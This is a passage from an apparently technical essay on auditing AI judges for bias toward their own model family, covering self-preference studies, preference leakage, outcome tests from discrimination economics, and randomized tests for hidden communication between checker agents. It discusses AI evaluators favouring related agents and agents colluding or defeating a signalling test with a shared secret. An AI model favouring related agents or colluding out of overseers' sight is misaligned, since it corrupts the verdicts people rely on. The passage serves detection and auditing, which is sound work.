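P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other three candidates = 4/3 × [b(f) + γ(f, f)].

The 4/3 appears because the other three candidates' effects must average −1/3 of the family's own. The result still includes the family's strength, b(f), so a judge from a strong family looks biased and one from a weak family looks fair.

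Comparing judges on one candidate gives

P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other three judges = 4/3 × γ(f, f).

The candidate is the same throughout, so its strength cancels. The table shows both calculations, with small differences due to rounding.

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average support for other families | Difference between candidates | Other judges' support for this family | Difference between judges |
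|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

After correcting for answer quality, the Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family the same lift of 0.076. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge almost perfectly fair, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers about as much support as anyone else's, while the other three judges gave them much less. The uncorrected measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall ability, compared with −0.24 for the corrected one.

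The two measures have the same average over all four families, about 0.067, because the candidate effects add up to zero. The flawed measure therefore correctly shows whether the panel as a whole has a family bias, but it misidentifies which judges have it. A company that used it to decide which judge to drop would have dropped Qwen and trusted Yi.

### How solid the 6.7 points are

The models were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, which are all old by now. The candidates answered 194 prompts. Each of the four judges compared all six pairs of families on every prompt, in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge graded text it had written.

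The pooled effect of 0.067 means that a family got 6.7 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated by resampling whole prompts, runs from 0.053 to 0.084. Awuni and colleagues tried 72 variations of the analysis, and the effect was positive in all of them but ranged from 0.039 to 0.231. Removing the Qwen judge nearly halved the pooled effect, to 0.037. The effect looks reliably positive for these models, but its size depends a good deal on which judges are on the panel and how ties are counted.

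An effect of this size can change results. It is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, although the two scales differ slightly. When one judge on a panel came from the same family as one of the candidates, the panel's verdict differed from that of a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

A lift of this kind might still be deserved, because the Yi judge might detect real merits in Yi's answers that the other three miss. To check this, three researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Awuni and colleagues dropped one researcher before the analysis, partly because that person's labels agreed poorly with the others'. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, and verdicts from all four AI judges were available for 248 of those.

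In these 248 pairs, sharing a family with the judge raised a candidate's odds of support by about 45%. Adding the human verdict to the regression left the figure almost unchanged, at 47%. If better quality explained the increase, this adjustment should have reduced it. However, the two researchers disagreed on a third of the pairs, so adjusting for their verdicts may not remove all of the difference in quality.

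The order of the answers mattered even more than family. The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, and in 55.4% of cases they picked a different winner when the order changed. Indecision alone can't produce a rate that high, because a judge that picks one of the answers with probability p in either order changes its pick with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A judge that picks the first answer with probability q, whatever the answers are, changes its pick with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma changed its pick on 78.8% of pairs, which corresponds to picking the first answer about 88% of the time.

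Awuni and colleagues averaged the verdicts from the two answer orders, so a pair with contradictory verdicts counts as a tie. This prevents a preference for the first answer from being mistaken for family bias, but it also removes any real family bias on those pairs. Among pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, the lift was 0.211. More consistent judges, such as Qwen, supply more of those pairs, so this figure isn't a corrected estimate.

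### Judges that give scores

When judges give marks instead of picking winners, a(j), the judge's general leniency, is no longer zero. A lenient judge gives its own family higher marks than the other judges do, but it also gives every other family higher marks. The auditor therefore has to work out how far the judge's marks exceed the other judges' marks for its own family, and then subtract the same difference for the other families.

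*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) has figures that show how this works. Two judges scored explanations, written by AI agents, of how parts of a neural network function. These are the scores for task accuracy:

| Judge | Agent running on GPT-5.4 | Agent running on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

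Both judges prefer the Gemini agent. But the GPT judge gives the GPT agent 0.06 more than the Gemini judge does, and the Gemini agent 0.05 less. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 0.06 − (−0.05) = 0.11 in favour of the judges' own families. For description quality, the same calculation gives −0.03, and the paper reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own family.

With only two judges, we cannot tell how much each contributes to the 0.11. The GPT judge may favour GPT, the Gemini judge may favour Gemini, or both. *GAUGE* (2026) has the same limitation. Its Claude Opus 4.8 judge scored Claude agents 0.75 points higher on a seven-point scale than its GPT-5.5 judge did, after adjusting for the difference in how the two judges scored other agents. The Claude judge may have favoured Claude agents, or the GPT judge may have scored them harshly.

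Favouritism is easier to detect with a larger panel. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models grade one another's conversations about images, then subtracted each judge's average and each candidate's average from every score. All eleven models favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest model, a small version of Qwen, favoured itself by 12.9 points, which was nearly half of the combined total. The other ten averaged about 1.6.

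A judge's leniency towards all models can be much larger than its favouritism towards its own family. *Re-Search* (2026) tested how well models could work out a research idea by asking questions. With leniency subtracted, three judges each rated their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than other judges did. One of them, Gemma 4, rated every model about 1.2 points higher than the other judges did. An auditor who forgot to subtract leniency would mostly be measuring leniency.

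### Medical answers ranked by the models that wrote them

The models in the medical study are newer, and the effects are larger. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that practising American doctors had asked an online service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without seeing which model wrote which.

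For each answer, they subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven judges. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the difference is 2. This again compares judges on the same answer. Ranks also remove differences in leniency, because every judge must use each position once.

On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight models favoured their own answers.

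| Model | Rivals it ranked below its own answer | Average rank from all eight judges | Positions gained from its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.62 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 6.52 | 0.73 |
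| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.99 | 0.32 |

The first column of figures compares how one judge ranks different candidates, and it misleads in the same way as before. The Qwen models rank their own answers higher than the other judges do, but this column makes them look modest because they rank most of their rivals higher still. The gap is largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose figures imply that it ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7.

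The last column also has a weakness, because an answer can't rank higher than first. The other judges already ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0, so Opus could raise them by at most about one position, and it raised them by 0.97. Ansari and colleagues treat the differences between models in this column as differences between judges, but Opus's figure may reflect this limit more than how strongly Opus favours itself.

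The results for scores differed again. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did. It was evidently strict with every model, since it still ranked itself above nearly all its rivals.

Several changes to the set-up made little difference. Without the five scoring criteria, the effect was 1.26 positions on a sample of 100 questions. When Ansari and colleagues put the models' names on their answers to 200 questions, the effect fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. So a company gains little by hiding names from its judges in a task like this one. In 200 simulated patient consultations, the effect was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, but present however much of the conversation the judges saw.

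The study cannot establish who was right about any answer. A review by doctors was unfinished when the paper came out. Each model also answered each question only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if they answered again.

### Siblings

Companies are more likely to have a judge from the same family as an agent than a judge that is the same model. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Because this average includes each model judging itself, they say they can't tell whether a model also favours the other model in its family.

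The size of the effect suggests that models also favour their siblings' answers. If each model favoured only its own answers, including the sibling's verdicts would have cut the effect by about half, to roughly 0.6. If both published figures are plain averages over the same rankings, a model ranks its own answer about 1.4 positions higher than judges from other families do, and its sibling's about 1.2 positions higher.

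*K-Bench* (2026), which grades AI agents on scientific requests, found something similar for one of the same models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself an extra 0.83 points after adjustment for the other judges' scores, about twice the gap between first and second place. It gave its sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna, an extra 1.10. It ranked Luna second out of nine models, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth. This could be an honest disagreement about quality, according to the paper.

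A judge doesn't always favour other models from its own family, though. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had four judges grade AI agents handling customer complaints. They put the judges' scores on a common scale and found that each judge gave its own model its largest bonus, between 0.09 and 0.27 standard deviations. The GPT-5 judge gave GPT-5 a bonus of 0.09, but it gave the older GPT-4o only 0.03, which was not statistically significant, and marked GPT-4o mini down by 0.12.

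The same judges also gave bonuses and penalties to models outside their families. DeepSeek's judge gave GPT-5 a bonus of 0.13, almost as much as the 0.15 it gave its own model, and Llama's judge marked GPT-5 down by 0.22. An auditor who tests only related pairs won't know whether their lift is unusual, because that requires comparing it with the full range of bonuses and penalties between unrelated models.

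### Small and reversed effects

Some judges are biased against their own family. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, used the corrected measure on judges that compared pieces of writing advice. Gemma's judge favoured its own family by 3.8 percentage points and Llama's by 2.6, but Qwen's was biased against its own by 2.8. In the earlier study by Awuni and colleagues, which tested versions of the same models, Qwen's judge favoured its own family by 7.6 points. The task was different, and many of the candidates in the later study had gone through extra training. Either difference could have reversed the sign, so an auditor can't use a judge's figure from one kind of work to correct its verdicts on another.

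*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study of negotiation, also found that some judges favoured their own family and others were harsher on it. Eight AI judges read transcripts of bargaining between AI agents, counted the lies and rated each side's reputation. GPT judges counted 0.063 more lies per message by GPT models than the other judges did in the same transcripts. Grok's judge counted 0.078 fewer by Grok, and Claude's counted 0.034 fewer by Claude. On reputation, only Claude's judge was harsher on its own family, and no family effect exceeded 1.3 points out of 100.

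Zhu and colleagues call these effects small, and leaving out all same-family scores moved none of the 13 models more than two places in the ranking. But some models told fewer than 0.1 lies per message, and an error of 0.078 is large relative to that rate.

Two studies also used human judgments. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted both the human scores and the scores of judges outside the family, and found no significant preference for any of three families. The largest difference was 0.035 standard deviations, with judges scoring their own family more harshly. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human annotators and unrelated judges in seven languages, and found a preference in nine of twelve related pairs of judge and writer.

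Own-family preference is therefore common but not universal, and its size varies greatly between judges. Several of these studies also found that it barely changed their rankings. This is somewhat reassuring for a company choosing between models that differ widely in quality, but less so if the judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts, because a small bonus can change the result for work close to the pass mark.

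### Text that the judge finds predictable

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. It can do the same for text that another model wrote, and these probabilities measure how familiar the text is to it. Awuni and colleagues recorded this measure for every answer. Judges gave tokens in their own family's answers an average log-probability of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other families' answers. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 50% and 25%, so their own family's text was roughly twice as predictable to the judges.

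Predictable answers also got more support. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their regression, the coefficient for sharing a family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant (p = 0.006).

The regression does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Coefficients in this kind of regression can change when the researcher adds a variable, even if that variable explains none of the original effect. Training on similar text could also make a judge both predict an answer well and rate it highly, without one causing the other. Predictable writing may also be clearer. Awuni and colleagues suggest an experiment that varies how predictable a text is while keeping its quality fixed. They measured predictability only over the first 400 characters, so the 61% figure might differ for whole answers.

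In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models choose from a shared list instead of writing their own text, so that wording could not reveal which model was responsible. Ten models each chose 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as events and characters, and repeated this 30 times. The models then rated one another's selections. Their choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

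Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher than other models'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. A separate analysis that kept all ten judges found no significant self-preference either.

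Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own selections should have seemed familiar to it. But Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity in the wording, which this experiment removed. The two results are compatible if judges respond much more to how a text is written than to the choices behind it.

Shared style is a related explanation, though researchers haven't measured it well. Awuni and colleagues scored how similar each judge's texts were to each candidate's in general meaning and tone, and this similarity did not predict support (p = 0.91). Their measure would miss habits such as using bullet points or hedging, which a judge might well reward.

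### Preference leakage

Developers often train a new model, called the student, on text that an existing model wrote. A judge related to the existing model may favour the student. *Preference Leakage* (2025) named this effect and measured how it depends on the relationship between the judge and the existing model.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Average leakage score |
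|---|---|
| One is descended from the other, same instructions used in training | 19.3% |
| Same series of models | 8.9% |
| Different series | 2.8% |

The score measures how strongly judges favour the students linked to them. It falls as the link weakens, which is good evidence that the training text carries the preference.

Leakage makes family names a poor guide to which models are related. A student model built on Llama and trained on text from Claude counts as a Llama, yet a Claude judge may favour it. A company that buys an agent may not know whose text it was trained on. If some of the supposedly unrelated judges or candidates have links like this, the crossed design will also give the wrong estimate, because the comparison group includes related models.

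*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of an AI coach for dental hygiene, tries to separate the two kinds of link. The Qwen and Granite judges are from the same families as the student models, a Claude judge is from the same family as the source of the training data, and the Gemma and GPT judges have neither link. One drawback is that the only judge linked through the training data is also a larger model that runs with different settings. A fuller test would use several judges for each kind of link.

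Predictable wording, shared style and leaked preferences can all produce a family bias without a hidden channel. The judge's training shapes how it reacts to the answer in the log, so the bias requires neither a message from the candidate nor knowledge of who wrote the answer. The same bias would appear if one company's judge graded another company's agent, even if the two companies had never dealt with each other.

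An auditor who suspects a private arrangement can run a fresh copy of the judge's model, with the same instructions, on the same work. If the fresh copy favours the related agents just as much, the model itself is enough to explain the favouritism. If only the deployed judge favours them, the auditor can look for a cause in that deployment, such as the judge's memory of earlier tasks or access to a shared file. This check would miss a signal that every copy of the model responds to.

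### A bias that all the judges share

The crossed design measures how a judge differs from the other judges. Suppose every judge on the panel gives one family 5 points more than it deserves. The difference between the family's own judge and the other judges stays the same, and the estimate of the family's strength, b(f), includes the extra 5 points.

This could easily happen with AI judges, since judges from different developers often make the same mistakes. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with an average improvement of 1.31 places in rank. If the extra length added nothing useful, every judge would overrate a family that writes long answers, and this shared bias would look like quality in the crossed design.

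*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match how the model described itself in a questionnaire, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Adding more AI judges or swapping the order of answers doesn't remove a bias that the judges share, because those remedies deal only with differences between judges.

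The choice of comparison group matters even when only some judges are biased. In figure skating, measuring a judge against colleagues who had also raised their scores made the favouritism look smaller. Pombal and colleagues found the same problem on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where their reference was a majority vote by judges from five model families. GPT-oss-120B had a self-preference ratio of 1.00, which means no self-preference, when the vote included its own family. The ratio rose to 1.26 when they excluded that family.

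The opposite error occurs if the other judges are unfairly harsh to a family, because its own judge will then look biased for scoring it correctly. The γ's for each candidate add up to zero by definition, so one judge's favouritism and the other judges' harshness produce the same numbers. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a measure of quality from outside the panel.

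## Checking verdicts against an independent measure of quality

An answer key can reveal a bias that every judge on a panel shares. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models from different developers mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions. On 13 questions, all five gave full marks to an answer that human markers gave zero. One of these answers calculated the force on the bottom of a swimming pool but left out air pressure, which accounts for most of that force. An auditor with only the models' verdicts would see unanimous agreement in these cases. When the models also received the correct solutions, such cases fell from 13 to 2.

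The models also relied on wrong solutions. When the researchers supplied deliberately false ones, the panel's average error rose to 32% of the available marks, from 13% with no solution. If a company gives its judges the same faulty answer key that the auditor uses, their verdicts will match the key and look accurate to the auditor.

### Tasks with a right answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, all of which a program can check. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of the same seven rivals, seeing each pair in both orders and without the models' names. The most useful comparisons are those where exactly one answer is correct. In these, a judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful if it is wrong.

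When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, picked its own answer to one of these maths problems, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was correct, it still picked its own 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on factual questions.

Both maths figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose it is right in 960 of 1,000 comparisons and picks its own answer in 940 of those, as well as in 34 of the 40 where it is wrong. It picks its own answer 974 times in total, and that answer is right in 96.5% of those cases. But when its answer is wrong, it still picks it 85% of the time. A company that uses the model to check work should worry about the 85%, because it needs the model to catch those wrong answers.

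Even the 86% doesn't establish favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem is probably also a poor judge of solutions to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that is only confused should vote for either wrong answer about equally often. The table shows the average probability of such a vote. For news summaries, which have no right answer, "wrong" means that GPT-5 preferred the alternative.

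| Judge and task | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons in repeats of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. That average combines judges that clearly favour themselves with judges that are harsher on themselves, so it shouldn't reassure a company whose judge favours itself. The result for Qwen2.5-72B on maths is also based on only 20 wrong answers.

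Some wrong answers are more convincing than others, which could distort the comparison, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated it using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent but noisier. An auditor interested in related agents should also choose substitutes from unrelated families, because a judge may favour answers from its own family as well as its own answers.

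The control also weakens the evidence for one proposed remedy. Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Against the new baseline, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models often favoured themselves more when they reasoned first.

### Human marks

A program can't check an essay, so the physics study also used human markers. Five people who didn't know which essays were AI-written gave the human-written ones an average of 66.2 out of 100 and the AI-written ones 66.4. The AI markers scored the AI-written essays lower in nearly every version of the experiment, the opposite of what favouritism towards AI writing would produce. The experiment didn't test whether an AI marker favours essays written by models from its own family.

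The human averages are also weaker evidence of equal quality than they look, because the human markers barely agreed on which essays were better. Their average rank correlation was 0.054. If marks contain almost no information about quality, any two groups of essays will get about the same average, even if one group is much better, so the AI markers may have noticed real weaknesses.

AI marks can also be close to human marks without ranking the essays in a similar order. When Yeadon and colleagues gave a panel of AI markers some example essays with their human marks, the panel's average error fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, which is less than the 6.8 marks by which two human markers typically differed. But the panel's ranking of the essays was still almost unrelated to the human ranking. The error fell because the panel had moved its marks close to the usual human mark.

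An auditor should therefore check that human markers agree with one another before using their marks as a standard. The human markers did agree on a third task, marking graphs of physics data, where the AI markers' rankings correlated with theirs at 0.84 to 0.91.

### Judging an evaluator by later results

A company without an answer key may still find out later how the work turned out, such as through bug reports or customer complaints. The economist Gary Becker proposed using later results to detect discrimination in lending. Comparing approval rates can mislead because one group of applicants may be more creditworthy, so Becker looked at whether approved borrowers repaid their loans. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender may be approving only exceptionally safe minority applicants. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024),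 this outcome test has become one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination.

An AI evaluator may be applying a lower standard to related agents if the work it passed from them fails more often than the work it passed from others.

But the same pattern can appear when every agent is held to the same standard. Suppose an evaluator judges each agent's chance of success perfectly and passes every agent whose chance is at least 60%.

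| Agents | Stronger half succeed | Weaker half succeed | Share passed | Success rate of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 95% | 30% | 50% | 95% |
| Related | 65% | 30% | 50% | 65% |

The outcome test finds a 30-point gap in success rates, which suggests strong favouritism, although the evaluator ignored identity completely. The gap arises because the unrelated agents that passed were far above the threshold, while the related ones only just cleared it. Economists call this problem inframarginality. Bias affects where the threshold is, but a success rate averages over everyone who passed, including those far above it.

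The test can even identify the wrong group as the target of discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes imaginary police officers who search 71% of red drivers and find contraband on 39% of those, and search 64% of blue drivers and find it on 44%. The lower success rate for red drivers suggests that officers need less suspicion to search them. The figures are consistent with officers searching red drivers when the chance of finding contraband is at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%. But they fit equally well with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, in which case officers need less suspicion to search blue drivers.

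Simoiu and colleagues estimate the bar applied to each group by assuming that the group's chances follow a certain family of curves and fitting those curves to data from many police departments. They applied this method to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the simple outcome test could mislead in practice. Their answer depends on the assumed curves, which nobody can observe. An earlier fix by Anwar and Fang compares how officers of different races treat the same groups of drivers, so it can't detect a bias that all the officers share.

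### Comparing work near the pass mark

If the evaluator gives scores, an auditor can compare later success rates among only the work that barely passed. Suppose the pass mark is 60, a score normally equals the work's percent chance of success, and the evaluator secretly adds five points to related agents' work. Of the work that scored 60, unrelated agents' work will succeed 60% of the time and related agents' work 55%. This difference reveals the fixed bonus, which counting who wins near-ties would miss.

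The method needs a lot of data close to the pass mark. Detecting a difference between 60% and 55% nine times in ten, with a 5% false-positive rate, takes about 2,050 barely passing tasks from each group. Widening the range of scores adds tasks but brings back inframarginality.

*An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) applies the idea to rankings. An unbiased ranker should never put a candidate above one who can be expected to do better, so the auditor checks whether candidates from one group tend to do worse than those placed immediately below them. The test can miss a small bias, because neighbours in the list may differ in their chances of success by more than the bias. If those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbours differ by 10 percentage points on average in a list of nine, and by one point in a list of 99.

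### Strict and lenient evaluators

Many evaluators give only a pass or a fail, so there is no score to show which work barely passed. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) addresses this problem for judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Courts in Miami and Philadelphia assign these judges to cases almost at random, and some judges are stricter than others. The defendants near the margin are those whom a lenient judge releases and a strict one would detain.

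An auditor can do the same if a company randomly assigns tasks to a strict checker and a lenient one. In this made-up log, each checker gets 1,000 tasks from each group.

| Agents | Strict checker: passed | Later failed | Lenient checker: passed | Later failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 500 | 20 | 600 | 60 |
| Unrelated | 500 | 65 | 600 | 85 |

The failure rate at the margin is

(extra failures under the lenient checker) / (extra passes under the lenient checker).

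This rate is 40 out of 100 for related agents and 20 out of 100 for unrelated agents, so the checkers accept riskier work from related agents. The plain outcome test gives the opposite result, because only 7% of all passed work from related agents later failed, compared with 14% of that from unrelated agents.

The bail data showed a similar reversal. Among defendants at the margin, white defendants were 22 to 23 percentage points more likely than black defendants to be rearrested before their cases ended, which suggests that judges held black defendants to a stricter standard. Simple averages suggested, if anything, a bias against white defendants.

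The method depends on several assumptions:

- Assignment is as good as random, so both checkers get the same mix of work.
- A checker affects the later result only by passing or failing the work. One that also sends back useful comments breaks this assumption.
- The lenient checker would pass everything that the strict one passes. This fails if one cares mostly about style and the other about correctness.
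- The checkers' strictness varies in small steps. Otherwise the extra passes include work well above the bar. Arnold and colleagues calculated that this could distort their result by at most 1.1 percentage points.

*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that even when all this holds, the test can still give the wrong answer if evaluators consider anything besides the measured outcome. Suppose a checker tolerates less risk on complex tasks, and passes a task of complexity v only if the chance of failure is at most 0.6 − v, whoever did the work. Unrelated agents fail with probability v, and related agents, which are less capable, with probability 2v. The checker will pass unrelated agents' work up to a complexity of 0.3, where 30% of it fails, and related agents' work up to 0.2, where 40% of it fails. The test finds a gap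 of 10 points even though the checker applies the same rule to everyone. This happens even if both groups get the same mix of tasks.

The problem disappears if the evaluator's bar depends only on the agent's group. The failure rate at the margin should then rise steadily from the strictest evaluator to the most lenient, which an auditor can check. Canay and colleagues point out that the estimates for the bail judges don't appear to do so.

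In *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) reply that their critics define bias differently. Under their own definition, a judge is biased if he or she holds marginal defendants from different groups to different standards, even if those defendants also differ in other ways. They give the example of a judge who is stricter with everyone from a mostly black neighbourhood because of hostility to black people. A definition that compares only defendants from the same neighbourhood would not count this judge as biased.

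An AI checker that is lenient towards a format only related agents use raises the same question. If favouritism means a better verdict for identical work, this checker shows none, yet related agents still benefit, so the auditor has to choose a definition before running the test. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* argues more narrowly that a gap at the margin can show that an evaluator doesn't rank cases by an accurate prediction of the required outcome. The gap may still come from an honest mistake, since a checker may overestimate its own family's work because it overlooks the same faults they do.

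### Work with no later result

Outcome tests also need later results that don't depend on who did the work. Arnold and colleagues note that if police are quicker to rearrest black defendants who commit new crimes, arrest records will understate the bias against them. A company has the same problem if the program that looks for bugs in finished work runs on the same model as the checker, because both may miss the same faults.

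Rejected work usually has no later result, so an auditor can find bad work that was accepted but not good work that was rejected. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) describes this problem in hiring, where an auditor can see how well people perform only if the employer hired them.

The checker passed 70% of related agents' tasks and 55% of the rest. If 90% of the passed work in each group turns out to be good, then between 63% and 93% of the related agents' work was good, depending on how much of the rejected work was good. For the unrelated agents, the range is 49.5% to 94.5%, so we can't tell from the log which group did better work.

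An evaluator that passed everything would reveal the average quality of each group's work. If work is randomly assigned to evaluators, an auditor can estimate that average by extrapolating from the most lenient ones. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used random assignment to estimate the average risk of white and black defendants in New York City. They concluded that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates came from the disparate impact of judges' decisions rather than differences in risk. The extrapolation is least reliable when even the most lenient evaluator rejects a large share of the work.

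A company that has kept the rejected work has an easier option, because it can test old code or have people grade old reports. Suppose it checks a random sample of the rejected tasks and finds that 20% of those done by related agents were good, compared with 35% of those done by unrelated agents.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Good work that passed | Good work that failed | Share of good work that passed |
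|---|---|---|---|
| Related agents | 630 | 60 | 91% |
| Unrelated agents | 495 | 158 | 76% |

The groups did work of similar quality, 69% good against 65%, so quality explains little of the original 15-point gap. The checker was much more likely to reject good work from unrelated agents. That could happen without favouritism if their good work was harder to recognise, for example because it used unusual methods.

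## What changes when the auditor can vary the inputs

A checker that rejects good work from unrelated agents may be biased against those agents, or it may only be reacting to their unusual methods. An auditor often can't tell which from an old log. An auditor who can rerun the checker can put different names on the same work, and if the verdicts change with the names, the methods aren't the reason.

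An auditor who varies the inputs goes beyond an outcome-only audit by creating new data. The advantage comes from choosing the inputs at random, for example by flipping a coin. An unrecorded common cause can reproduce any pattern in an old log, but nothing two agents share, such as a model, a prompt or a blind spot, can affect how the auditor's coin lands. If an agent's decisions are statistically dependent on the coin flip, the flip must have influenced them by some route.

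### Giving one agent private information

The simplest experiment is a signalling test. Suppose two checkers, A and B, grade the same 1,000 pieces of code, and the company doesn't allow them to communicate. For each piece, the auditor tosses a coin. On heads, B gets a private report that the code has a bug, and on tails it gets nothing. A never gets the report. If no information passes from B to A, then

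P(A passes the code | B got a report) = P(A passes the code | B got nothing).

Suppose A passes 300 of the 500 pieces of code for which B got no report, but only 255 of the 500 for which B got one. A difference this large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. A shared model doesn't explain it, and neither does difficulty, because the coin splits hard and easy code evenly between the two groups, apart from chance variation.

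A positive result shows that information travels from B to A, but it may travel by a permitted route. For example, A might be able to see B's verdicts on a dashboard. The auditor should therefore close every permitted route before running the test.

A negative result is less informative than a positive one. With 500 pieces in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so the test could miss a weak influence. The test also covers only the kind of information that the auditor varied. If the auditor varied only the bugs, the test would miss two checkers who tell each other which suppliers to help but never mention bugs.

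The auditor's choice of input greatly affects statistical power. Suppose A secretly copies B's verdict on a random tenth of the code. If a bug report lowers B's pass rate by 30 points, it lowers A's by 3, and the auditor needs about 5,800 pieces in each group to detect the drop nine times in ten. If the auditor instead flips a coin and tells B to pass everything on heads and fail everything on tails, A's pass rate changes by 10 points, and about 525 pieces in each group are enough.

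### A channel that neither agent's record reveals

Two agents can defeat the signalling test by scrambling their answers with a shared secret. The CHSH game from quantum physics, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, shows how they can do this and how an auditor can catch them.

In each round, the auditor sends agent A a random bit x and agent B a random bit y, each either 0 or 1. Neither agent sees the other's bit. They answer with bits a and b, and *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* gives the rule for winning as

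a ⊕ b = x ∧ y.

In words, the answers must match, unless both agents received a 1, in which case they must differ.

The agents can agree on a plan in advance, but without communicating they can't win more than 75% of the time. Let a₀ and a₁ be A's planned answers to a 0 and a 1, and b₀ and b₁ be B's. To win every round, they need

a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁.

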